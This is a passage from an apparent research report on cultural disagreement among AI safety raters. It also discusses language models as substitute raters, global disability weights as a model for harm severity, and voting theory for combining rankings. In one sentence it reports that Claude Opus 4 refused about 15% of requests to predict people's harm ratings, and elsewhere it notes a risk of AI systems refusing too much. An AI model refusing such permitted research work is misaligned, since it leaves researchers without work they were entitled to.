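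Recruiting more raters doesn't solve this problem, because a larger panel makes the label more likely to match the majority's view. Suppose a quarter of all raters belong to a community that considers a response unsafe, and everyone else considers it safe. With three randomly chosen raters, the number AILuminate uses, the label is "unsafe" only if at least two come from that community, which happens 16% of the time. With 31 raters, the label is "unsafe" about 0.1% of the time.

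Whether that is a fault depends on what the vote is for. AILuminate's raters apply a written policy, so a vote mostly corrects misreadings of it. If evaluators instead want to know what people themselves consider unsafe, the five objectors have not misread anything, and the vote picks the larger group's view.

### Datasets that keep every vote

To study this loss, researchers need the individual votes and some information about the people who cast them. *DICES Dataset* (2023) provides both for conversations with chatbots. It contains many ratings of each conversation and presents the votes as distributions across ethnic groups, age groups and genders. One version has 990 conversations, each with about 52 ratings from a pool of 119 raters in the United States and India.

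Later datasets covered more countries and other kinds of content. For D3 (Davani et al., 2024), the source of the comment about the Church, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated about 4,600 texts. For DIVE (Rastogi et al., 2025), 636 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images. These raters lived in Britain or the United States but were born in 50 countries.

Few safety datasets record both where raters come from and their demographic traits, such as age and gender. Saakyan and colleagues looked for them by following citations from well-known papers and searching the main research conferences. Of the 1,062 candidates they found, only eight qualified. None of the eight had raters balanced by culture, age, gender and ethnicity together. In one, NLPositionality, 97% of raters came from a single cultural zone. In another, PRISM, people rated only their own conversations with a chatbot, so no two people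 judged the same item.

### How much a rater's culture explains

Cultural zones are groups of countries with similar average answers in the World Values Survey. They come from a map by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which places each country on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Countries in a zone need not be neighbours. For example, the Latin American zone includes the Philippines. Saakyan and colleagues assigned raters to zones by country of birth or longest residence, if the dataset recorded it, because recent migrants may still judge by the standards of their old country.

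They then used a multilevel model, which separates differences between raters from differences between items:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_C Cᵢ + β_D Dᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here Hᵢⱼ is rater i's rating of item j, and β₀ is a baseline. Cᵢ is the rater's cultural zone, and Dᵢ stands for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. The coefficients β_C and β_D measure how much each zone or trait raises or lowers ratings. The term uᵢ is how much stricter the rater is than others with the same zone and traits, vⱼ is how much worse the item seems than other items, and εᵢⱼ is whatever remains. For yes-or-no ratings, they used a logistic version of the same model.

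Adding the zones to a model that already included demographics improved its predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets. The last column of the table shows how much it reduced the unexplained differences in strictness between raters, the variance of uᵢ:

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | 379 | 18.5% |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% |
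| D3 | Offensive texts | 4,309 | 4.8% |
| Eight-country survey | 66 kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 1.1% |
| DIVE | AI images | 636 | None (not significant) |

The average reduction is 4.6%, or 5.1% if the model leaves out demographics. Without CulturalFrames, the average falls to 2.7%. CulturalFrames is also the hardest case to interpret, because raters from each culture judged their own set of images.

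About 95% of the differences in strictness lie between individuals within the same cultural zone, so two people from one zone differ almost as much as two people from different zones. In D3, differences between raters account for 22% of all the variation in ratings, the same share as differences between the texts and their topics. Cultural zones explain about a twentieth of the raters' share, or roughly 1% of all variation.

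Cultures may still rank harms quite differently despite that 1%, because the zone term adds the same amount to every rating a person gives and so only measures strictness. Suppose raters in one zone rate religious insults a point higher than raters in another zone do, and sexual jokes a point lower. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, the two zones have the same average, and the model estimates no difference between them. The disagreement ends up in the remainder, εᵢⱼ, which makes up 56% of the variation in D3. Polls have the same problem when they measure how worried a country is about AI but not which dangers its people fear most.

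D3 also shows that people with the same demographic trait may judge differently in different cultures. Women's ratings were on average 0.26 points higher than men's in the English-speaking zone but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. These differences nearly cancel out, so the estimated gap is only 0.03 points in a model without cultural zones. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women in one country would therefore not have represented men and women elsewhere. The other seven datasets showed no such interaction, but only D3 was balanced by gender and age group within each zone.

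### A score for culturally sensitive items

Saakyan and colleagues looked for items on which cultures disagree by sorting the countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map into four groups, based on whether their values are secular or traditional and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. They call an item culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one group would probably judge it unsafe. An evaluator who left that group out would label the item safe.

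The calculation starts with a group's votes on an item. If k of its n raters call the item unsafe, the share of all such people who would do so is probably near k/n, but a few votes leave a lot of uncertainty. Saakyan and colleagues start by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the votes, which gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. From this they calculate H, the probability that more than half of the group would call the item unsafe. The sensitivity score for group q is the probability that q has such a majority and that no other group r does:

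S_q = H_q × Π (1 − H_r)

For the comment about the Church, none of the eight secular raters called it unsafe, so H = 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002. All five traditional raters did, so H = 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.984. If these are the only two groups with enough varied raters to count, the traditional group's score is 0.984 × 0.998 ≈ 0.98, and the item is almost certainly culturally sensitive.

A group counts only if it has at least three raters who are not all of the same gender or age group (or ethnicity, in datasets where this rule was workable). In most datasets, any rating above completely safe counts as unsafe, so a group can object to an item even if its raters find it only mildly offensive. With a threshold of 0.5 for the score, about 10% of items in most of the datasets are culturally sensitive:

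| Dataset | Secular, self-expression | Secular, survival | Traditional, survival | Traditional, self-expression | Share of valid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 27 | 9 | 85 | 2 | 13.9% |
| DICES | 23 | – | 107 | – | 13.1% |
| CREHate | 33 | 92 | – | 49 | 11.1% |
| NLPositionality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1% |
| D3 | 126 | 12 | 289 | 58 | 10.9% |
| Eight-country survey | 0 | – | 2 | 0 | 3.0% |

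(The middle columns count the items to which only that group objected. A dash means that the dataset had no such group. NLPositionality had only nine valid items.)

Evaluators would most often lose the judgement of raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries, who were the only ones to object to 484 of the 915 items. This is partly because they object more in general. In D3, they would probably call 60% of texts unsafe, compared with 48% for the secular, self-expression group. CREHate had no raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries, so it can't show which items only they would have objected to.

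Saakyan and colleagues say in their conclusion that about 10% of *unsafe* items could be missed. But the 10% is a share of all valid items, including those that everyone considers safe, so the share of unsafe items that could be missed is higher. In DICES, the American raters would probably call 127 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and the Indian raters 223. Of the 127, 23 are unsafe only to the Americans, so at most 104 are unsafe to both groups, and between 246 and 350 are unsafe to at least one. The 130 culturally sensitive conversations are therefore 37% to 53% of those that at least one group considers unsafe.

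But some of the 10% is probably due to chance. Suppose opinion on an item is evenly divided in every culture, and two groups have eight raters each. One group's score will still exceed 0.5 in about 26% of such cases because one sample happened to include more objectors. Researchers could measure this effect by assigning raters to groups at random and counting the flagged items again.

A stricter threshold also removes most of the flagged items. Averaged over the six datasets, the share of items flagged falls from 10.5% at a threshold of 0.5 to 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9. About two thirds of the flagged items score between 0.5 and 0.7, so even if the method's assumptions hold, each of these has a 30% to 50% chance of not being culturally sensitive. But a low score can also come from having too few raters. If there are four groups of three raters, and everyone in one group objects while no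 one in the others does, the score is only 0.77. The evidence that culturally sensitive items exist is stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

The score also leaves out some disagreements, because it flags an item only if exactly one group objects. An item doesn't count if two groups object and two don't, or if three object and one sees only harmless humour.

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from all four groups, but that isn't enough if evaluators still use the majority vote of the whole pool. The five raters who objected to the Church comment were in the pool but were outvoted. In another example, 11 of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries objected to a post congratulating Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality", but only one of five from secular, survival-oriented countries did. The pooled vote is 12 to 8 for unsafe, mainly because the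 first group had three times as many raters. To keep the make-up of the pool from deciding the label, evaluators would have to look at each group's votes separately, as in metrics that keep disagreement visible.

The objecting group can be wrong too. Saakyan and colleagues warn that evaluators who always side with whichever group calls an item unsafe could make AI systems refuse too much or censor legitimate speech. For example, a Catholic reformer might well want help writing the comment about the Church.

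### What makes individuals differ

If most differences in strictness lie within cultures, other traits might explain them. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLURIHARMS* with 100 Americans, who all rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). The researchers had a language model write 62,612 prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, then chose the 150 mostly from the middle levels, where they expected people to disagree. One borderline prompt was a question about which tools the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

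Each rater also answered questions about demographics, moral values, empathy and familiarity with AI. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more abuse online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation made no significant difference on their own, though some of them affected how people judged particular subjects, such as harm to children.

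Someone's earlier ratings are more useful for predicting their judgements. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict their ratings of another 50. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it was given the average ratings of all raters instead. People therefore seem to have personal standards that aren't apparent from their traits, just as people in the thirty-hazard studies often disagreed with others in the same group.

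These shares apply to a set of prompts chosen to provoke disagreement, and all the raters lived in one country, so cultural differences could hardly appear. In a benchmark full of obviously dangerous and obviously harmless requests, content would probably explain a larger share and personal standards a smaller one.

### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Some apparent disagreement comes from raters who misread an item or click at random. The remainder in the D3 model, more than half of all variation, mixes such errors with people's honest reactions to particular texts. No statistical model can fully separate the two if each person rates each text only once. Researchers would have to show raters some items again, perhaps a week later and in a different order. People with settled views will mostly repeat their answers, which helps distinguish them from people clicking at random.

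Attention checks are a cheaper way to find careless raters. They are items with obvious answers, such as the two questions Li and colleagues used to explain their scale, one about the weather in Seattle and one about how to traffic children across borders. Anyone who rates the two alike isn't reading. DIVE used such checks and marked some raters for exclusion, and Saakyan and colleagues removed those raters before their analysis. They also dropped "unsure" answers from several datasets.

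A question that checks whether raters are careful works only if all groups agree on the answer. An evaluator who instead dismisses people for disagreeing too often with the majority will also dismiss careful raters from a minority culture. The data will then look better because the remaining raters agree more, but the evaluator will have removed judgements that a varied panel was meant to include.

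Patterns across raters also help distinguish real disagreement from carelessness, which should not depend on the topic or follow cultural lines. If five of the 13 raters of the Church comment had objected for reasons unrelated to culture, the chance of those five being exactly the five traditional raters would be 1 in 1,287. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for this item considered alone. However, Saakyan and colleagues chose it from 4,453 valid items in D3, and a few equally striking splits could arise by chance among that many. The evidence for a real difference would be stronger if the same group also objected to other insults to the clergy.

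The predictions in *PLURIHARMS* also suggest that raters weren't clicking at random, since random answers would not help predict later ones. They don't prove that raters were careful, because someone who gives every prompt a 90 without reading it is also easy to predict. In the multilevel model, such a person looks like an unusually strict rater. Evaluators can catch this habit by checking whether a rater's answers differ between harmless and dangerous items.

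### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting people from many countries is expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models instead. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo-SafetyBench, a set of 43,050 prompts based on DICES, each paired with a demographic profile. Gemma-7B, GPT-4o and LLaMA-2-7B were given the prompts and profiles and rated the risk from 0 to 1. The average ratings for different profiles were similar. GPT-4o's ratings, for example, averaged 0.41 for men and 0.39 for women. By age, they averaged 0.36 for people aged 18 to 25 and 0.46 for those over 40. The paper concludes that this kind of evaluation can be "both scalable and demographically robust".

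No human raters took part in this test, so it can't show whether people with those profiles would agree with the models. Small differences between profiles may only mean that the profiles hardly affected the models' answers. The models may also reverse differences found among people. All three gave slightly higher risk ratings for male profiles than for female ones, whereas women gave higher ratings than men in *PLURIHARMS*, in CREHate and in the American surveys of health and environmental risks.

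The paper's main measure is also unreliable. Naseem and colleagues define demographic sensitivity as the average squared distance between each subgroup's mean rating and the overall mean. They report GPT-4o's sensitivity as 0.119 in a table and 0.092 in the text, but their published subgroup means imply a value below 0.01.

Saakyan and colleagues compared models' predictions with human ratings. For each item from D3, CREHate and DICES, the models predicted whether a majority of each cultural group would call it unsafe. The researchers trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on part of the human ratings, and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to answer as raters from each group. They scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses unsafe items or flags safe ones.

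The models did better than a program that always answers "unsafe" on DICES and CREHate, but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups. On D3, they did the same as that program or worse for the secular, survival group and the traditional, self-expression group. The program is easier to beat on DICES because the American raters there would call only about 13% of conversations unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" therefore gets an F1 of 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the secular, self-expression group in D3.

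Limited evidence suggests that larger models may not do much better. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and several Claude models on predicting individual Americans' ratings. GPT-5 was the most accurate but was still off by 19.5 points, almost the same as GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 refused about 15% of the requests. The predictions also relied on 100 ratings from each person, so the models could extend a human panel's work but not replace the panel. Newer models may do better, and evaluators could test them against the same human ratings.

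A more modest use is to let a model choose which items people should rate. Saakyan and colleagues trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B to distinguish the 485 culturally sensitive texts in D3 from 485 that every group considered safe. The models reached F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.72, compared with 0.67 for labelling everything sensitive, and only Gemma's improvement over that baseline was statistically significant. Models trained on D3 also didn't perform well on CREHate or DICES.

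Even so, a weak filter could save some work. In D3, about 11% of texts are culturally sensitive. If a filter caught 72% of these and wrongly selected 28% of the rest, about 24% of the texts it sent to raters would be sensitive, roughly twice the share in a random selection. The gain would probably be smaller, because a model trained in this way also tends to select texts that every group considers unsafe.

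## Disability weights in health as a universal severity scale

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) is an international project that estimates how much health people in each country lose to each disease and injury. Since the 1990s, it has used the same severity weights for every country. These disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. Blindness has had a weight of 0.187 since the 2013 round of the study, whether the person lives in Sweden or Bangladesh.

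Disability weights are the closest precedent for a universal set of severity weights for AI harms. They come from surveys of the public, which researchers have repeated in several countries to see whether people there agree.

### From a weight to years lost

The GBD adds up lost years of healthy life, called disability-adjusted life years or DALYs. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, explain the sum:

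DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate the first term by multiplying the number of deaths by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. They calculate the second by multiplying the number of people living with a condition by its disability weight. Suppose a disease kills 100 people 30 years early and leaves 10,000 others living for a year with a condition weighted 0.2. The deaths add 3,000 years and the illness adds 2,000, for a total of 5,000. The second term works like the weighted sum for AI systems, with the number of ill people in place of the failure rate.

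### How researchers measure the weights

The first full set of weights, published in 1996, came from a panel of ten medical experts, according to *Review of disability weight studies*. Critics doubted that so few professionals could represent everyone's views. For the 2010 round, Salomon, Vos and colleagues therefore surveyed the public, as they report in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They wrote short descriptions of 220 conditions in everyday language, covering symptoms and what the person can't do. Most descriptions leave out the disease's name, because the stigma attached to a name such as AIDS could affect the answers.

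Respondents then read about two imaginary people with different conditions and said which one was healthier, repeating this for 15 randomly chosen pairs. The question was deliberately about health rather than welfare, which also depends on things like insurance and family support. Salomon and colleagues expected people from different societies to agree more about who is healthier than about whose life is going better.

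Probit regression turns these choices into positions on a scale. It assumes that the further apart two conditions are in severity, the more people will agree about which is worse:

P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(s_B − s_A)

Here s is a condition's severity, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any difference in severity into a probability. If 84% of people say that the person with condition A is healthier than the person with B, B is one unit more severe than A. If 69% say the same of B and C, C is half a unit more severe than B. The model then predicts that 93% will say the same of A and C. The assumption can fail when a difference is small but obvious. Almost everyone would say that someone missing one toe is healthier than someone missing two, and from that comparison alone, the model would estimate a large difference in severity.

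At this stage the scale has no zero and no meaningful unit. It can show that C lies further from A than B does, but not that C is twice as bad, and it doesn't include death. To place the conditions between 0 and 1, Salomon and colleagues needed anchoring questions, which compare two health programmes. One saves 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the other saves a larger number, from 1,500 to 10,000, from a lifelong condition. Respondents say which programme does more good. If people on average find 1,000 deaths and 5,000 cases equally bad, the condition has a weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

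The web survey put these questions to some respondents for 30 of the conditions. The researchers used the answers to fit a line between the two scales:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = a + b s

Here w is the disability weight, and a and b are the values that best fit the 30 conditions. The same line then gives weights for all 220 conditions.

This last step is the weakest. The largest number offered is 10,000, so the questions can't directly test any weight below 0.1, yet 58 of the 220 weights are below 0.05. Those weights depend on extending the line beyond the range of the questions. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* warns that weights can dramatically affect the estimates for common mild conditions. If 100 million people have a condition, raising its weight from 0.003 to 0.009 adds 600,000 lost years.

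### The evidence for common weights

Salomon and colleagues surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, by phone in the US and at home elsewhere. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered on the web. They compared the severity scale from each survey's paired comparisons with the scale from all surveys combined. The correlation was 0.9 or higher for every survey except the one in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. They concluded that concerns about differences between societies "may be overstated".

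Each survey was also part of the combined data, which raises its correlation with them somewhat. Comparing the web survey directly with the Tanzanian one avoids this problem and still gives a correlation of 0.89. That is strong agreement between mostly university-educated internet users and the residents of Pemba Island, only 1% of whom had any higher education. The answers from Bangladesh were the noisiest, so its lower correlation may reflect misunderstanding as much as different views.

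The samples were narrower than the list of countries suggests, since only the American one was national. The Bangladeshi respondents all lived in one rural subdistrict and the Peruvians in Lima. More importantly, the household surveys left out the anchoring questions, which compare illness with death. Those answers came from web volunteers, of whom 93% had higher education and 44% lived in the United States. The evidence for common values therefore covers how conditions compare with each other, but not how illness compares with death.

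Haagsma and colleagues repeated the web survey in 2013 with 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Correlations between pairs of countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, and 82% of the 172 weights they could compare fell within the GBD's uncertainty intervals. But they had to use the GBD weights to anchor their own, which makes the two sets more alike. They also caution that all four countries are rich.

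### High correlations and large differences

Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. In a 1999 study by Üstün and colleagues, 241 health professionals, policymakers, people with disabilities and carers from 14 countries ranked 17 conditions. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) reports that the rankings differed significantly between countries for 13 of the 17 conditions. But with about 17 people per country, the study was better suited to detecting differences than to measuring their size.

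Japan provides much better evidence. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 37,318 people with nearly the same questions as the GBD. The Japanese weights had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the GBD's, but for 55 of 226 conditions, one weight was more than twice the other. Kidney dialysis had a weight of 0.278 in Japan and 0.571 in the GBD. If 100,000 people spent a year on dialysis, they would lose 27,800 years of healthy life by the Japanese weight and 57,100 by the GBD's.

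A correlation of 0.88 is compatible with such differences because the weights range from 0.004 for mild anaemia to more than 0.7 for an untreated spinal injury. Everyone agrees about which of those is worse, much as everyone in the eight-country survey agreed about clickbait and child exploitation. A decision between two serious conditions can still come out differently. By the GBD weights, preventing one case of dialysis does as much good as preventing three cases of blindness. By the Japanese weights, it does less good than preventing one. (The Japanese uncertainty intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the order in Japan is not certain.)

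*Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 39,446 questionnaires collected in the Chinese province of Anhui and found differences from the GBD about as often. The largest difference was for mild cannabis dependence, which was weighted 0.405 in Anhui and 0.039 in the GBD. Agreement was closest between Dutch and other European respondents, in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024). It was weakest in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, where Neethling and colleagues interviewed 677 people about 51 conditions.

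| Survey | Respondents | Compared with | Correlation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 3,994 | European weights | 0.94 | 54% of 140 weights outside the European intervals |
| Japan | 37,318 | GBD | 0.88 | 24% of 226 weights differ more than twofold |
| Anhui | 39,446 | GBD | 0.87 | 22% of 172 weights differ at least twofold |
| Lavender Hill | 677 | GBD | 0.44 | 75% of 51 weights outside the GBD intervals |

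(Neethling and colleagues' abstract calls the 0.44 an R², but the p-value they report fits an ordinary correlation.)

The last column mixes two measures, and the share of weights outside an interval depends on how wide the interval is. The Dutch weight for dialysis, 0.556, counts as a disagreement because it is above the European interval of 0.432 to 0.544. It would have counted as an agreement under the wider 2010 GBD interval of 0.397 to 0.749. The Dutch figure of 54% therefore doesn't mean that the Dutch disagree with other Europeans more than the Japanese disagree with the GBD.

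### Differences in values and differences in method

Some of these differences come from how the surveys describe each condition. After critics objected to the wording of the 2010 descriptions, researchers rewrote 33 of them for the European survey. For example, they added incontinence to the description of spinal injury and social isolation to that of severe hearing loss. Between the 2010 and 2013 rounds, the weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215, and the weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296. Both increased more than sixfold. Only four of the 226 conditions differ that much between Japan and the GBD, so changing a few words in a description can affect its weight more than respondents' nationality does.

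Anchors can matter just as much. The anchoring questions failed in Japan. About half the respondents chose each programme, however severe the condition, which suggests that many were guessing. Nomura and colleagues therefore reused the anchoring answers from the GBD's 2010 web survey. Haagsma and colleagues had found the same problem in Europe, and suspect that the questions are too demanding for most people and that the GBD's volunteers coped better because they were highly educated and interested in the subject. So the Japanese figure of 0.278 for dialysis combines Japanese views on how dialysis compares with other conditions with mostly foreign views on how illness compares with death.

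Two sets of disability weights for Anhui province suggest that the choice of anchor can change the results. A national Chinese study had already estimated weights for the province using Chinese anchoring answers, while He and colleagues used the GBD weights as their anchor. The national study's weights for Anhui were about three times as high for mild anaemia and mildly impaired distance vision. He and colleagues suspect that the different anchors caused the gap, though they lacked the data to prove it. Both conditions are also among the mildest, where the weights depend most on extrapolation.

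Confusion probably explains part of the disagreement in Lavender Hill. Respondents rated moderately impaired vision as worse than blindness, and mild dementia as worse than moderate dementia. The interviews were in English, although some people spoke Afrikaans at home. The researchers tried a simpler anchoring question, about how many years of life people would give up to avoid a condition, but the results were the opposite of those from the paired comparisons. They also fell back on the GBD weights.

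Other differences look real. Japanese respondents gave higher weights than the GBD to injuries and to losses of sight and hearing, and mostly lower weights to mental disorders. Üstün and colleagues had found the same pattern in Japan two decades earlier with a different method. In Lavender Hill, an untreated forearm fracture had a weight of 0.488, compared with 0.043 in the GBD, and severe intellectual disability had the lowest weight. Neethling and colleagues suggest that people in a poor community may value physical mobility more than mental abilities. This is plausible where people earn their living by manual work, but the survey didn't test it.

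He and colleagues found that Anhui's weights were closer to those of other Chinese provinces than to foreign ones, and they argue from this that weights differ less between places with similar cultures. Their comparison with Japan doesn't fit this well. Japan and China belong to the same cultural zone, yet 20% of the weights differed at least twofold between Anhui and Japan, nearly as many as between Anhui and the GBD. An evaluator would therefore gain little by using Japanese weights for all of East Asia instead of the global ones.

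Education and occupation can matter too. Neethling and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Jelsma and colleagues in which health professionals in Zimbabwe ranked 22 conditions very similarly to the GBD's experts (a correlation of 0.91). The local professionals' rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 with those of the Zimbabwean public. A survey of doctors in many countries could therefore find near-universal agreement among them even if their patients would rank the conditions differently. In the Netherlands, by contrast, correlations between groups with different levels of education were above 0.95.

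### One set of weights or many

The main argument for a single set of weights is that it makes countries comparable. Mild depression has a weight of 0.145 in the GBD and 0.060 in Japan. If Japan switched to its own weights, its recorded burden from mild depression would fall by 59% with no change in anyone's health. A reader who compared Japan with Sweden couldn't tell whether the Japanese were healthier or just rated depression as less severe.

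A second argument is that two people with the same symptoms have lost the same amount of health, so neither should count for less because of where they live. Local weights would also give a majority power over people with conditions it misunderstands or looks down on. Few respondents in Lavender Hill are likely to have had a severe intellectual disability, but their answers gave it a weight of only 0.040.

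The argument against a single set of weights is that the same condition does more harm in some places than in others. Losing a leg harms a bricklayer more than an accountant, and harms both more in a city without ramps or disability insurance, but a single weight treats these losses as equal. Salomon and colleagues can reply that insurance and ramps change a person's welfare, not their health, and that the GBD measures only health. This keeps the measure consistent, but a government deciding what to spend on amputees presumably cares about how they live.

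Health is also hard to separate from welfare in a survey. The description of severe hearing loss now includes social isolation, which depends partly on how other people behave. In Anhui, infertility had two to three times its GBD weight, which He and colleagues link to the traditional view that having no children is the worst failure of duty to one's parents. Respondents who hold that view may have been judging family duty rather than health.

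Salomon and colleagues also note that public policy in a democracy should take account of the public's views, which is one reason to survey the public instead of experts. But this reasoning supports national weights at least as well as global ones, since Japanese voters have little influence on an average of mostly foreign answers.

*Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, from the 2015 GBD round, states that global comparisons would keep the common weights even if surveys confirmed that communities differ, but that countries could use local weights for their own analyses. Nomura and colleagues recommend the same approach for Japan. In the 2021 round, *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* still applied the common weights in every location. This compromise is sensible because countries need common weights to compare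 themselves with each other but not to set their own budgets, although it means that the same patient can have two official weights.

### Applying the method to AI harms

The survey suggested earlier, in which people compare pairs of AI failures, could copy much of this method, starting with the narrow question. Respondents could read about two people harmed by a chatbot's answer, such as one who lost savings to a scam and one whose medical records became public, and say who was harmed more. But a narrow question can leave out things people care about. When the GBD began asking only who is healthier, the weight for infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01, probably because people don't think of someone who can't have children as ill. A question about harm to one person would similarly leave out most of what people object to in religious insults or election lies.

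The sample has to include people who rarely answer web surveys, and the researchers have to test every description and translation before the survey starts. Nomura and colleagues blame translation for a moderate infection having a higher weight than a severe one. In the European and Dutch surveys, people gave the same answer to a repeated pair only about three-quarters of the time, so individual answers are unreliable even when national averages are stable.

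Anchoring the scale would be the hardest part. A weighted sum requires ratios between harms, which paired comparisons alone can't provide. Ordinary respondents in Japan and Europe could not handle the questions meant to provide these ratios for illness and death. Until someone finds questions that people can handle, a survey of AI harms could establish the order of severity in each country more firmly than the weights.

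Evaluators should therefore publish an interval for each weight and check whether the ranking of systems changes within it. In the invented example of communities X and Y, system B becomes safer once religious insult gets more than about 17% of the total weight. If the surveyed weight is between 5% and 15%, system A is safer across the whole interval. If it is between 10% and 30%, the evaluator should report that the ranking depends on the weight. The intervals should also reflect different wordings and anchors, because an interval that covers only sampling error would have missed the sixfold change for hearing loss.

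The analogy with health has limits. Hardly anyone thinks blindness is good for a person's health, so people disagree only about how bad it is. With AI, they may disagree about whether a response is harmful at all, as the raters did about the comment on the Catholic Church, and a severity weight can't settle that disagreement. AI harms also lack a natural upper end like death. A rigged election harms a whole society, and no number of deaths is obviously equivalent to it.

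The GBD also counts people who are already ill, while a safety benchmark scores responses that may never hurt anyone, so even with agreed weights, evaluators would have to estimate the local chance of harm separately.

The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study needs common weights because it compares countries, but a safety metric compares AI systems. If evaluators in Japan applied Japanese weights to every system, they could still rank the systems fairly for Japanese users. They would only be unable to give each system a single grade for the whole world. Comparability is therefore a weaker reason for common weights in AI than in health, and the case for them has to rest more on the claim that equal harms deserve equal weight.

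## Combining different rankings in one metric

Even if researchers could measure every community's severity weights exactly, an evaluator would still have to combine them to produce one worldwide score. Social choice theory, which grew out of the study of voting, examines rules for doing this. Here the "voters" can be people, communities or tests, and the alternatives being ranked can be harms or AI systems.

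### A majority that contradicts itself

A simple rule is to compare the harms two at a time and follow the majority. Take communities X and Y from the two-system example, whose weights imply the first two rankings below, and add an invented community Z:

| Place | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | Weapons help | Religious insult | Encouragement of self-harm |
| Middle | Encouragement of self-harm | Weapons help | Religious insult |
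| Mildest | Religious insult | Encouragement of self-harm | Weapons help |

Communities X and Y rank weapons help as worse than encouraging self-harm, and X and Z rank encouraging self-harm as worse than religious insult. Weapons help should then rank as worse than religious insult, but Y and Z rank religious insult as worse. The majority rankings form a cycle, although each community's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

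An evaluator could hold the votes one after another, with each winner going on to the next vote, but then whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the first vote is between weapons help and self-harm, weapons help wins but then loses to religious insult, which is ranked as the worst harm. If the first vote is between self-harm and religious insult, weapons help is ranked as the worst instead.

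If three communities each ranked three harms at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. A list of 66 harms contains 45,760 sets of three, so even fairly similar rankings could produce a cycle somewhere.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated measures of performance as voters ranking language models on HELM MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Majority voting sometimes produced cycles. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures (accuracy, speed and brevity). They found at least one such cycle in 51 subjects. But across all the combinations of models, measures and subjects in their main test, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

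Majority voting works if the rankings share some structure. With three harms and an odd number of voters, it works if there is one harm that no voter ranks mildest. X, Y and Z each rank a different harm mildest, which makes a cycle possible. If Z swapped its last two harms, nobody would rank weapons help mildest, and the majority would support X's ranking. This is a simple case of single-peaked preferences, in which the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from their favourite.

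Gordienko and colleagues found this structure in almost every case when all three measures were versions of accuracy, but in only 40% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Rankings of harms might be similarly orderly if communities differed along a single dimension, such as from traditional to secular values. But the World Values Survey map needs two dimensions to describe them, so evaluators shouldn't assume that rankings of harms will have this structure. Someone could check using the published answers to the eight-country survey.

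### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns several rankings into one. The last column below gives a common rule that violates each:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting, used only when preferences are single-peaked |
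| Social Ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on every pair |
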